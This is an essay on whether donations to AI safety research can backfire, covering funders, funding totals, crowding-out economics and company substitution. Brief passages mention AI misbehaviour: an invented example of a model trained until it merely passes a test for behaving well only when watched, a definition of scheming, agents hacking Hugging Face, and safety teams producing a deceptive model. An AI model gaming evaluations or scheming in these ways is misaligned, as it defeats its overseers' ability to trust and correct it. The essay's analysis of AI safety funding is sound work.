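# Whether donations to AI safety research can be counterproductive

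## Who funds AI safety research, and what counterproductive means

AI safety research is meant to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it is technical. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal workings to find out how it arrives at its outputs. Others design evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. The rest is policy research on the laws, standards, inspections and international agreements that might make developers take more care.

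Philanthropists fund much of the AI safety research done outside AI companies, hoping to lower the risk from AI. Their donations might achieve nothing, or they might be counterproductive and increase the risk, for example by helping a company release a more powerful system sooner. How seriously to take either possibility depends partly on who gives the money and what would have happened without it.

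AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind fund their own safety teams from revenue and investment. University groups rely on government and philanthropic grants. Some governments have their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Research charities, which depend most heavily on donors, are nonprofits that mainly produce research rather than a service whose recipients can be counted. They include Redwood Research, which studies how to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it is working against its developers, and Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Some projects combine several sources of funding. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the UK institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include philanthropic funds as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

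### From donor to researcher

Donors can give directly to a research charity, but the money often goes through a grantmaker, a person or organisation that decides which projects receive a philanthropist's money. Someone with $1,000 to give might send it to the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. Researchers apply to the fund, typically for between $10,000 and $150,000, and its staff choose which applications to support.

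EA Funds, which runs the fund, argues that most individual donors do better by giving through it than by choosing grants themselves. It reasons that donors without contacts tend to hear of the visible organisations, which need more money least, while fund managers who have reviewed thousands of applications know which projects lack funding and can check each one with less effort. EA Funds has an obvious interest in donors believing this, but it concedes that some well-connected donors may find better grants than a fund would.

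Larger donors have other routes. Longview Philanthropy advises people who give at least $1 million a year, designs their giving strategies and recommends grants. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has a large staff who look for projects themselves. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, uses what it calls the S-process, in which several part-time recommenders state how valuable each further dollar to each applicant would be, and software turns their answers into an allocation. Manifund, the online platform that publishes the bulletin, gives budgets to individual "regrantors", who pick projects on their own judgement.

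Some of these funders give money to organisations that make grants themselves, so adding up the funders' totals counts some dollars twice. In 2025, Coefficient made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. By November 2026, BlueDot had itself made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million.

### How much money, and from how few people

In the table below, Coefficient Giving's row comes from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The other rows come from Manifund, which combined the funders' statements with its own guesses. A dash means neither source gives a figure for that year.

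| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | What kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (technical safety, security, fieldbuilding) | $168M | $351M | over $1B | Commitments for 2024 and 2025; its own expectation for 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | $0 | $250M | Manifund's guess; the Foundation has published no list of these grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | less than half of 2025 | over $60M | $200M | Own figure for 2025; for 2026 an aim from a page Longview has since removed |
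| Macroscopic | – | $30M | up to $100M | Own plan for 2026, covering all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | about $100M | Own plan; over $60M raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $41M | $35M | $64M | Own totals for all causes, mostly AI; 2026 still open to revision |
| Lightcone Commons | – | $0 | about $45M | Own expectation for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | about $15M | $40M | Manifund's estimate for 2025; private communications for 2026 |
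| Schmidt Sciences | – | $10M | $20M | Own announcement for 2025; Manifund's estimate for 2026 |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | about $0 | $11M | Manifund's projection from grants up to 1 November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | – | about $10M | Manifund's estimate from a pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
| Manifund | – | $6M | $8M | Own payments, projected from 1 November |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | $5–6M | $1.2M | $4M | Own records to 2025; Manifund's estimate for 2026 |

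These numbers are rough. Coefficient counts commitments, which may cover several years of spending. For example, its 2026 total includes more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Manifund puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $409 million because it added up the public grants lists of two whole funds, a different category from the one Coefficient reports. Manifund has published two 2026 figures for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, $40 million in the bulletin and $25 million in Trace, its database of grants. Manifund calls Trace's totals for funders that do not report their donations "best guesses". The table leaves out most government money and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

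Even funders' own forecasts have been unreliable. In March 2026, Alexander Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organisation's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. In August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient accounts for 69% of the about $508 million in the table's 2025 column and 54% of the 2026 column. It seems too early to say that funding has become less concentrated, because more than half of the 2026 money outside Coefficient consists of Manifund's guess for the OpenAI Foundation and the target that Longview has taken down. Without those two rows, Coefficient's 2026 share is 71%.

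Some of the smaller funders also share donors with the largest one. Manifund reports that Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million SFF recommended in its 2026 main round and Tallinn the other $34 million, and that both are backing Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme modelled on SFF's. Coefficient, meanwhile, no longer distributes only one couple's money. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, though that figure covers all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare.

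The concentration of funding also affects applicants. The funders that Manifund lists as taking general applications (SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund) account for about 8% of the 2026 column. Coefficient publishes open calls on particular subjects but finds most of its grants through its own research. Several other large funders look for projects themselves and take no unsolicited proposals. A researcher with an unfashionable idea depends heavily on the opinions of a few dozen grantmakers.

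### The money that may be coming

The sums in the table may soon look small. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) pointed to the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, then worth about $220 billion, and to the giving pledges of Anthropic's founders. She estimates that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended philanthropy across all causes.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026) explains what this means for charity in the Fortune article *'Voluntary, revocable'*. TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more at $95 a share. Three trading days after the launch, the price was $87.64. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion at that price, into a Public Benefit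 Fund. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the IPO price, but the company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Little of this can move before spring 2027. Many of the company's 5,300 employees cannot yet sell or give away most of their shares, and the founders may have to wait until late in the year, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. The law requires no annual payout from donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor recommends grants later, so shares put into them can stay there indefinitely. One participant in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* observed that the wealthy have tended to give 1% or 1.5% a year, while Ransohoff's estimate assumes something in the range of 10%, but thought that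 her total could equally be far too low.

The amount that will go to AI safety is even less certain. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, not AI safety. Employees choose their own causes. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that TechCrunch interviewed staff and institutions and found that the likely recipients are AI safety groups and organisations tied to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give wherever the evidence suggests a dollar does the most good. That movement also favours global health and animal welfare. Still, even a small share of the money would greatly increase the field's funding. Five per cent of the employees' estimated pledges, before any match, is $1.15 billion, about what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

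### Four ways for a grant to disappoint

A donation meant to reduce risk from AI is counterproductive if it makes that risk higher than it would have been without the donation. Comparing risk before and after the donation would be misleading, because the risk may rise or fall for unrelated reasons.

People use "counterproductive" more loosely than this, for complaints that differ widely in seriousness. An invented example helps to separate them. Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a two-person research charity to build a test that detects whether an AI system behaves well only when it believes someone is watching. Suppose also that a working test, properly used, would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by two in a billion.

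The test may fail. If the researchers spend a year on a method that does not work, write nothing up and move on to other jobs, the donor's $100,000 is wasted, but the probability of catastrophe is the same as it would have been without the donation.

In another case, the test works, but a fund was about to pay for it and withdrew on hearing of the donation. The world would have had the test either way, so the donation's effect depends on what the fund does with the $100,000 it saved. The donation cuts the risk by 1.5 in a billion if the fund's next project does so, and has no effect if the fund leaves the money in the bank. This is called displacement, or crowding out, and its size depends entirely on what other donors do next.

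Now suppose that no fund was interested, so the test exists only because of the donor. It works, and the risk falls by two in a billion. Another charity could have used the same $100,000 to cut the risk by five in a billion. The loss of three in a billion is a good reason for the donor to choose more carefully next time, but the world is still safer than if the donor had kept the money.

In the last version, the test works in the laboratory and an AI company adopts it. The company then trains its next model until it passes, but the model learns only how to pass the test. Reassured, the company releases the model six months earlier than it otherwise would have, and the probability of catastrophe rises by three in a billion. This is the only version in which the donation does harm, because the risk would have been lower if the donor had spent the $100,000 on something unrelated to AI.

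Let R₀ be the risk without the donation, R₁ the risk with it, and R* the risk if the same money had gone to the best available alternative. Waste means R₁ = R₀. A grant that does some good, but less than it could have, gives R* < R₁ < R₀. Harm means R₁ > R₀. Displacement can lead to any of these outcomes, because R₁ then depends on where the other donor's money goes.

Waste and harm also require different evidence. To show that a grant was wasted, a critic only has to show that nothing came of it. To show harm, a critic has to name a chain of events by which the grant raised the risk and give a reason to think those events would not have happened anyway. A long record of failed projects is a serious criticism of a research charity, but the failures don't by themselves show that it did harm.

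A donor must decide before knowing which version will come true, so the decision has to rest on the expected effect. Suppose the test will either cut the risk by two in a billion or raise it by three in a billion, and let *p* be the probability that it raises the risk. The expected reduction per billion is 2(1 − *p*) − 3*p*, or 2 − 5*p*, which is positive as long as *p* is below 40%. If *p* is 10%, the grant is still worth making, at least if the donor has no better use for the money. If *p* is 50%, the donor should expect to do harm. Donors don't have such numbers for real grants, and much of the disagreement about AI safety philanthropy is over whether *p* is closer to 5% or 50%.

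### Why donors give

The usual argument for giving starts from neglect. AI safety was a tiny field a decade ago, and its funders maintain that good projects still go without money. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's CEO letter that by early 2025 the main bottlenecks in technical safety were funding and talent, no longer a lack of useful research directions, and that Coefficient responded by raising its technical grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Manifund reports that in a small 2026 grant round, the platform grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 received money. An endorsement is only a reviewer's opinion, and some of the unsuccessful applicants may have found money elsewhere. Coefficient also says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, the shortage of people may limit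 what additional donations can achieve.

The argument for giving soon is that transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale) may arrive within a few years, and organisations need time to hire and plan. Coefficient therefore thinks money received today is worth more than the same amount in two years, even if many new donations are coming. EA Funds sees those expected donations as another reason to give now, because someone has to start the organisations that will later spend them.

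Supporters of early grants can point to some successes. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a research training programme. Its first cohort had five fellows; it now trains around 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how $143,000 from four regrantors launched the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation to which Coefficient has given $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far. However, the funders picked these examples themselves, and a few successes don't show how the other grants turned out.

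The third consideration is independence, which favours donors over companies regardless of the total amount of money. A company's safety team works for an employer that profits from releasing models. Researchers with outside funding can examine the company's conduct and publish without its permission. Redwood's chief scientist, for example, helped with an independent investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. Some funders have formal rules to protect this independence. Coefficient invests in some for-profit AI companies, but by default it donates the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial stake in the policies it pays people to study. The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, which would rule out any of the billions Anthropic's staff have pledged.

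## When a donation displaces other donors or better projects

A donation can lead another funder to move its money, or it can discourage a better team from starting. People call both effects "crowding out." Moving money from one good project to another rarely does harm, but losing a better team can leave the world worse off even if the funded work is useful.

### When another funder moves its money

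Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a charity that studies deception in AI systems, and a fund responds by cutting its planned grant to the charity by $60,000. The charity has only $40,000 more than it would have had without the donation, but the fund can spend the $60,000 on its next choice.

Let *c* be the share of the donation that the fund withdraws, *g* the value per dollar of the charity's work and *a* the value per dollar of the fund's next choice. Each donated dollar then puts 1 − *c* dollars into the charity and *c* dollars into the next choice, so its effect is

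(1 − *c*)*g* + *ca*.

With *g* = 1, *a* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.6, the effect is 0.4 + 0.42 = 0.82. Ignoring the fund would give an estimate of 1, and treating the displaced money as worthless would give 0.4.

As long as *c* lies between 0 and 1, the result is a weighted average of *g* and *a*, so it can be negative only if one of them is negative, meaning that the charity's work or the fund's next choice increases the risk from AI. If *a* were −1, the effect would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the donor would have done harm by paying for good research. That seems unlikely with a careful fund, but someone who thinks badly of a fund's other grants has a reason not to take over its good ones. If the fund's next choice is better than the charity, displacement improves the result.

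The value of *a* also depends on whether the money stays in the field. If the fund spends it on an art museum, *a* is zero for this purpose and the donor gets 0.4. If the fund keeps the money for two years, *a* is somewhere in between.

When a donation draws in other money, *c* is negative. Suppose the fund adds 50 cents for each donated dollar. The effect is 1.5 − 0.35 = 1.15. The fund's 50 cents add 0.15 rather than 0.5 because they came from another project. A donor who hears that a gift will "unlock" someone else's money should ask where that money would have gone.

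### When a project keeps a better one from starting

A donation can pre-empt a better project. Suppose a charity has a 10% chance of persuading a government to require independent testing of AI systems, and a second team with better contacts would have a 30% chance. Officials will listen to only one such group, and the second team drops its plan when it hears that the charity has money.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival project would have existed without the donation, and *b* its value per donated dollar, in the same units as *g*. The donation's net effect is *g* − *pb*. If a 10% chance of success is worth 1, then *g* = 1 and *b* = 3. With *p* = 0.4, the effect is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, because the donation adds a 10% chance of the testing law but removes a 12% chance of it.

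Pre-emption differs from overlooking a better project because it requires a rival that would have gone ahead if the donor had done nothing. In the example, the donation does harm once *p* exceeds *g*/*b*, which is one third. If the rival were only 20% better than the charity, *p* would have to exceed 83%.

The formula also assumes that the rival's money and staff achieve nothing elsewhere. Suppose the rival would have cost as much as the charity, and its backers instead spend their money on something worth *a* = 0.7 per dollar. The effect becomes *g* − *p*(*b* − *a*), or 1 − 0.4 × 2.3 = 0.08, which is slightly positive. The harm is also smaller if the rival starts a year late rather than never.

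Kokotajlo and Oprea, in *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), give a general argument that ambitious projects run this risk. If reaching a goal would be a great success, someone else might reach it anyway. There is also some chance, perhaps a smaller one, that an attempt will prevent or weaken a better one, for example because a more competent person would otherwise have noticed the need and taken up the work. If that person would have succeeded and the actual project fails, the loss is as large as the success would have been. This is one of several reasons they give for expecting some altruistic projects to do enormous harm.

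I think this establishes that the danger exists, but it says little about how often a better rival is waiting.

A donor with no reason to think the rival better or worse than the funded project should set *b* equal to *g*. The effect is then *g*(1 − *p*), which is never negative if the funded work is good. To expect harm, the donor needs reason to believe that the likely rival is more than 1/*p* times as good as the funded project. The rival may be better because the first people to start a project are sometimes the most eager rather than the most able, although they may also be the ones who understand the problem best.

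In AI safety, there often seems to be no rival project. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a call from Coefficient Giving, suggests that no significant project is pursuing most of the activities that would help, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries and better model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. If nobody competent has come forward in years, *p* is probably low.

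That evidence is about the past, however, and Coefficient is trying to change the situation. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which invites founders to start organisations from a list of initiatives it wants to fund. Manifund reports that funding ranges from $200,000 for a first attempt to more than $200 million for a large organisation. A donor who funds a weak team to fill one of the listed gaps is now more likely to pre-empt a stronger team than in 2024, because a major funder is actively looking for one.

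The risk of displacement also depends on the type of work. Several groups can study the inside of the same model, and they may catch each other's mistakes. A second attempt at a shared technical standard or a national advisory body is much harder. A donor worried about displacing a better team in such an area could fund six months of work before committing to five years, which would give that team time to appear.

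### Room for more funding, and donors who wait for each other

Displacement is less likely when a charity has valuable work that nobody else will pay for. Its room for more funding is the amount of extra money it could spend on work about as good as the work it is asking donors to support. Suppose a charity wants another $400,000 to hire two engineers. The first $400,000 donated pays for them, but the next $400,000 may go into the bank because the charity can't find two more people worth hiring. The average value of the charity's past work is the same in both cases, but the marginal value, the good done by the next dollar, is much lower in the second.

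Money the charity keeps in the bank can also displace other donors later. If the charity asks its largest funder for $400,000 less next year, the second donation has in effect gone to that funder a year later.

An unfilled funding gap doesn't prove that a donation will increase a charity's total funding. The largest funder may not have reached the charity's renewal yet, in which case a donation probably saves that funder money. If the funder has reviewed the proposal and prefers its other grants, a donor can pay for work that would not otherwise happen. Some funders leave part of a charity's budget unfunded because they want it to find other supporters.

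This last practice can lead to a stand-off. A small donor expects the large funder to pay for anything good, while the large funder hopes others will contribute, so the charity gets nothing. Suppose two donors have $100,000 each and a charity needs $100,000. Each donor values the charity's project at 10 points, its own next choice at 9, and the other donor's next choice at only 2.

If one donor pays for the project and the other funds its own next choice, the outcome is worth 10 + 2 = 12 points to the donor who paid and 10 + 9 = 19 to the donor who waited. If both wait, the outcome is worth 9 + 2 = 11 to each. Each donor would therefore rather pay than let the project fail, but would most like the other to pay. Donors who agreed about everything would not have this conflict, since the result would be the same whichever of them paid. They could still fail to fund the project if neither knew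 what the other planned.

Large projects can also fail because each donor expects the others not to give. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) describes projects whose fixed costs no single donor can meet. Suppose a secure computing centre costs $10 million and two donors can each give $6 million. A donor who expects nothing from the other has no reason to give, because $6 million won't pay for the centre. If both donors expect this, each is right to give nothing, even though they could fund the centre together.

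A large first gift solves the problem, because once one donor has given $6 million, the other can complete the project with $4 million. According to Andreoni, fundraisers for new buildings and similar projects commonly raise about 30% of the total from a few large donors before announcing the campaign. The first gift may also convince others that the project is good, since a donor who has examined it closely would be reluctant to risk so much money on a bad one.

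A conditional pledge offers some of the same assurance. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons on condition that other funders matched it. He avoided paying for the round alone, and the others knew that their contributions would bring in his money. The round has attracted far more than $20 million, but some of the other funders might have joined without the condition.

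### What economists have measured

Most of the evidence on displacement comes from studies of government grants to charities. In the simplest theory, donors care only about a charity's total budget and count their taxes as part of their contribution. Each dollar of government money then replaces a dollar of donations. Donors who also enjoy giving for its own sake, which economists call a "warm glow", should cut back less.

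Measuring whether government grants displace private donations is difficult because the same events increase both. After a hurricane, governments and private donors both give more to relief charities, so a simple comparison would make it look as if the grants encouraged the donations.

Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, tried to avoid this problem using the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002. Most provided human services, such as help with housing, food or employment. To isolate changes in grants unrelated to donors' generosity, they used the seniority of each state's members of Congress, who can influence where federal money goes. Without this adjustment, an extra dollar of grants was associated with 2.5 cents more in donations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With it, donations fell by 76 cents per dollar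 of grants, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for that fall of about 18 cents to $1.34.

Donors hardly reacted to the grants, but the charities spent about 14 cents less on fundraising for each grant dollar they received. Each fundraising dollar had brought in about $5.64, so the cut cost them about 80 cents in donations, while donors' direct response added about 4 cents. After counting the savings on fundraising, a charity with a new $1,000 grant had about $385 more to spend on its work.

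The estimate also drops to 55 cents without crime and legal charities and rises to $1.26 with environmental ones, though neither figure differs significantly from the main result. Andreoni and Payne's 2003 study, which they summarise in the later paper, found the same reaction among 233 arts organisations and 534 social service organisations followed for up to 14 years. A $1,000 grant reduced fundraising by $265 in the arts and $54 in social services.

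Studies in other countries have found different results. Andreoni reports that he and Payne found displacement of close to 100% among more than 13,000 Canadian charities. People who gave directly gave more after a government grant, but income from events such as gala dinners fell. In Britain, Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied over 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants of more than £60,000. A panel scored the applicants, and sometimes a charity with a slightly lower score won the money. The economists compared how the incomes of successful and unsuccessful charities changed. The grants increased total income and seemed to attract other money, especially for charities with incomes below £1 million. The benefit lasted well beyond the year of the award.

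Much of the disagreement seems to come from methods. The meta-analysis *Government support and charitable donations* (de Wit and Bekkers, 2017) found that about two thirds of earlier estimates showed displacement and one third showed the opposite. An extra dollar of government support reduced donations by an average of 64 cents in experiments, while donations rose by an average of 6 cents in data from outside the laboratory. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* concludes that there is little evidence of displacement.

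In these experiments, participants typically divide a small sum between themselves and a shared cause after the experimenter has taken a "tax" for that cause. They know exactly how much the tax contributed, and there are few other donors. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking argue in *Crowding-out or crowding-in* that these conditions make displacement stronger, since ordinary donors know very little about the government money a charity receives.

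The field average of 6 cents may be too optimistic for another reason. Andreoni and Payne's simple comparison also showed a small rise in donations, but it became a large fall when they corrected for common causes. If many of the other field studies lack a convincing correction, displacement could be substantial despite the average.

Research suggests that public funding for science attracts private funding, an effect called crowding in. ITIF (2013), a technology policy think tank, describes a World Bank meta-analysis of nearly 40 papers from 2004 to 2011, which found that government support significantly increases firms' research and development (R&D) investment. If a firm's total investment rises, the subsidy has not fully displaced the firm's own spending, but it could still have replaced part of it. The studies also covered very different subsidies and countries.

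### How far this applies to one dominant funder

AI safety resembles the laboratory more than the ordinary charity market in that its few large funders often read each other's grant lists and talk to the same charities. If Coefficient learns that a charity has received $1 million, it can easily take that into account. This suggests a fairly high *c* for charities that Coefficient already supports.

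However, the participants in those experiments keep any money they don't give, while a foundation has already set its money aside for charity. In the table, *g* is 1 and each row takes its *c* from one of the findings above. The middle column assumes that displaced money goes to private spending, and the last assumes that another funder spends it on work worth 0.7 per dollar.

| Source of *c* | *c* | Effect if *a* = 0 | Effect if *a* = 0.7 |
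|---|---|---|---|
| Field average, de Wit and Bekkers | −0.06 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Experiments, de Wit and Bekkers | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| American charities, Andreoni and Payne | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Canadian charities, Andreoni | about 1 | about 0 | about 0.7 |

Economists' disagreement about *c* matters a great deal if the displaced money leaves the field, but much less if a competent funder moves the money to its next grant. In this example, the donation would then keep 70% of its value even if displacement were complete.

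The finding about fundraising probably applies to AI safety charities in a different form. A small research charity doesn't hold fundraising dinners, but its director may spend weeks on grant applications and stop once the year's budget is secure. The funders the director would have approached then support other applicants, and the director has more time for research. Andreoni and Payne suggest that requiring charities to match part of a grant with new donations could reduce displacement. An AI safety donor could set a similar condition, though a charity with only four or five possible funders may have nobody left to ask.

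Some of their assumptions fit this field badly. Their estimates of what fundraising achieves depend on donors knowing little about a charity's current debts and rent, but a grantmaker considering a $5 million grant will probably ask to see the accounts.

These studies also mostly examine how small donors react to a large government grant, whereas an AI safety donor often needs to know how a large funder will react to a small gift. Large funders can respond too. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies of American higher education in which private giving led governments to reduce their subsidies, but they found little research on how foundations, businesses, governments and households affect each other's giving. The R&D studies are even less applicable, because a subsidy can make a firm's project profitable enough to justify more of the firm's own money, while a research charity has no profits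 to invest.

The British lottery study may be the closest match, because small charities applied for money to do distinct new work and a panel judged them. A first grant may make a new research charity credible to larger funders. AI safety has a few well-known examples of this, but nobody has compared funded and rejected AI safety charities as Andreoni, Payne and Smith did with applicants for lottery grants.

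### What other donors add to Coefficient's money

Coefficient Giving made the most specific claim about the value of additional donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It said it could typically point outside donors to grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding.

Good Ventures declines to fund some work that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, such as that of certain conservative groups that might be influential in AI policy. A donation to one of these groups doesn't displace Good Ventures money, so it displaces almost no funding unless another funder was ready to pay.

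Policy groups also care who their donors are. A right-of-centre group is more credible if its donors are identifiably right-of-centre, and a group working on European policy benefits from having European donors. A dollar from such donors can be worth more to these groups than a dollar from Good Ventures, even if both would pay for the same work.

Many charities also want only a minority of their money to come from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving describes the result as an implicit match, in which a dollar from someone else brings in about a dollar from Good Ventures. In the formula, *c* is −1 and the effect is 2*g* − *a*. If a marginal Good Ventures dollar and a dollar of the charity's work are both worth 1, the effect is 2 − 1 = 1, so the match adds nothing. For matching alone to make a donation worth twice as much as a Good Ventures dollar, the charity's work must be worth 1.5 per dollar,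 and for five times as much, it must be worth 3. The match is valuable only when the limit on Good Ventures' share is holding back unusually good work.

Coefficient also admitted to blind spots, such as being slow to recognise that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already supported some of this research. An independent funder can therefore add a great deal when it disagrees with Coefficient and is right. Coefficient's last reason was that the whole field is underfunded. It estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024. That comparison is weak evidence of what the next dollar would achieve in either field.

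The range of two to five deserves some caution because Coefficient gave no calculation for it and published it while trying to recruit donors. The claim was also about grants its staff had picked for people they advised, and the post invited donors who could give at least $250,000 a year. So it doesn't follow that $1,000 to a well-known charity is two to five times as good as a marginal grant from Good Ventures.

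Coefficient's AI safety giving has roughly tripled since then, and its September 2026 update did not repeat the claim. Some of the original reasons probably still apply. A larger budget doesn't make a group acceptable to Good Ventures or make an American foundation European. Larger grants can also make it harder for a group to limit one funder's share of its income. For example, Coefficient has recommended $68 million for Epoch AI over three years. If Epoch wanted to keep that below half of its income, it would have to raise more than $68 million from others.

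However, money from other funders has grown at least as fast as Coefficient's, so the gaps that were easiest to fill may already be filled. Moskovitz's gifts through SFF and Lightcone Commons may reach some groups that Good Ventures would not support directly, though that doesn't help a group that needs to list a donor other than him.

The main limit on Coefficient Giving's impact has also changed. In September, it said this limit was staff time rather than money, and that it would continue to turn down many proposals, including good ones. If an outside donor saves Coefficient $1 million, the money may now go unspent until someone has time to investigate another grant. Displacement then does more harm than it did when the next project was ready to receive the money. But a donation is also less likely to displace Coefficient's money if it funds a project that Coefficient's staff have no time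 to examine.

The best opportunities for outside donors in 2026 are therefore probably sound projects that Coefficient hasn't examined or can't support. Finding them takes judgement and time that many donors lack. Giving to a charity that Coefficient has just funded generously is easier, but the case for it depends on what the charity still can't afford. A donor considering giving $100,000 to Epoch would need to know what that money could fund that the new $68 million doesn't already cover.

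## How AI companies and governments respond to donor-funded safety work

In response to donor-funded safety research, an AI company may stop paying for work that a charity now does for free, or release a system it would otherwise have held back. A government that sees fewer accidents may put off regulation. Any of these reactions could make a donation counterproductive, even if the research is good and other donors don't change their giving.

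### When a company would have paid for the work

AI companies have commercial reasons to spend some money on safety. Customers avoid an AI agent that leaks their data, and a serious accident can bring lawsuits, bad publicity or new laws. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a simplified model in which a company keeps adding to its safety budget until another dollar there earns no more than another dollar spent on making its AI more powerful. If a charity supplies some of the same safety work for free, the company no longer has to pay for it. The post predicts that companies will spend most of the savings on racing each other.

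A donation can do harm this way only if the donated work resembles what the company would have bought, the company cuts its own safety spending in response, and it uses the savings in a way that does damage elsewhere. The displacement formula from the previous section, (1 − *c*)*g* + *ca*, gives the effect of each donated dollar, where *c* is the share of the donated work that the company would have paid for and *a* is the value of each dollar the company saves. With *g* = 1 and *a* = −0.5, the effect is 1 − 1.5*c*. This is about 0.63 if the company would have paid for a quarter of the work, and −0.35 if it would have paid for 90%. The donation does net harm if the company would have paid for more than two thirds of the work.

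The −0.5 reflects an assumption, probably a harsh one, that a dollar saved by the company does half as much harm as a dollar of safety research does good. If a company that spends $20 billion a year on AI development saves $1 million, its development budget grows by 0.005%, while the same $1 million might cover most of a small research charity's budget for a year. With *a* = −0.1, a donation does net harm only if *c* exceeds 91%. The post's author also doubts that these savings matter much, because companies' safety budgets are small, but thinks they could matter more in future.

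Publication can increase the savings because several companies can use the same work. Suppose three companies would each have spent $500,000 on a tool that stops agents from deleting files, and a charity publishes an equally good one for $1 million. The companies would have had the tool anyway, and together they save $1.5 million, or $1.50 per donated dollar. At *a* = −0.5, the effect is −0.75 per donated dollar.

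The forum post mentions that a donor who trusts a particular company, such as Anthropic, may see its savings as a benefit. But *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models an AI race in which subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably improve safety unless those developers are much more careful than their competitors. Published research also helps less careful developers.

Companies want some kinds of alignment research. One participant in *ceselder's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, says alignment is probably the biggest obstacle to the commercial use of AI agents, since customers need systems that follow their instructions. If so, *c* is likely to be high for research on making today's agents follow instructions.

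### What companies leave undone

Another commenter in the same thread says that some essential research, such as interpretability and preventing scheming, is unlikely to make AI more profitable. Scheming is when an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals while working towards others. Even *AI safety needs startups*, an essay urging safety researchers to build products, concedes that many nonprofits do critical work that is hard to support commercially.

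Competition gives companies a further reason to neglect such work. The company that reaches a powerful system first collects most of the reward, but everyone shares the damage from a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of the race, calls the resulting underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism. If a company would have spent nothing, *c* is zero and the donor gets the full value of the research.

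But what a company neglects can change quickly. For example, a test for scheming has little commercial value until an agent deceives an important customer. The forum post's author thinks substitution has played only a small part in past funding mistakes, because companies had little commercial interest in relevant safety work until recently. Now that this interest has grown, the author advises donors to be wary of projects that an AI company might produce itself within a couple of months. I think this advice is useful, though a small charity would often struggle to know what a company has planned.

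Outside researchers can also do work that a company cannot get from its own staff. If a charity checks a company's claim that its model is safe and finds it false, the company probably would not have paid for that finding. Some work may also be better done outside the company. One concern in the forum post is that teams trying to raise simple safety scores will hide a model's problems and produce a deceptive model.

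Even when displacement is complete, a donation can have a positive net effect if the charity does better work than the company would have done. Suppose the charity's work is worth 1 per dollar and the company's would have been worth only 0.4. The world gains 0.6 from the better work and loses 0.5 because of what the company does with its savings, for a net gain of 0.1.

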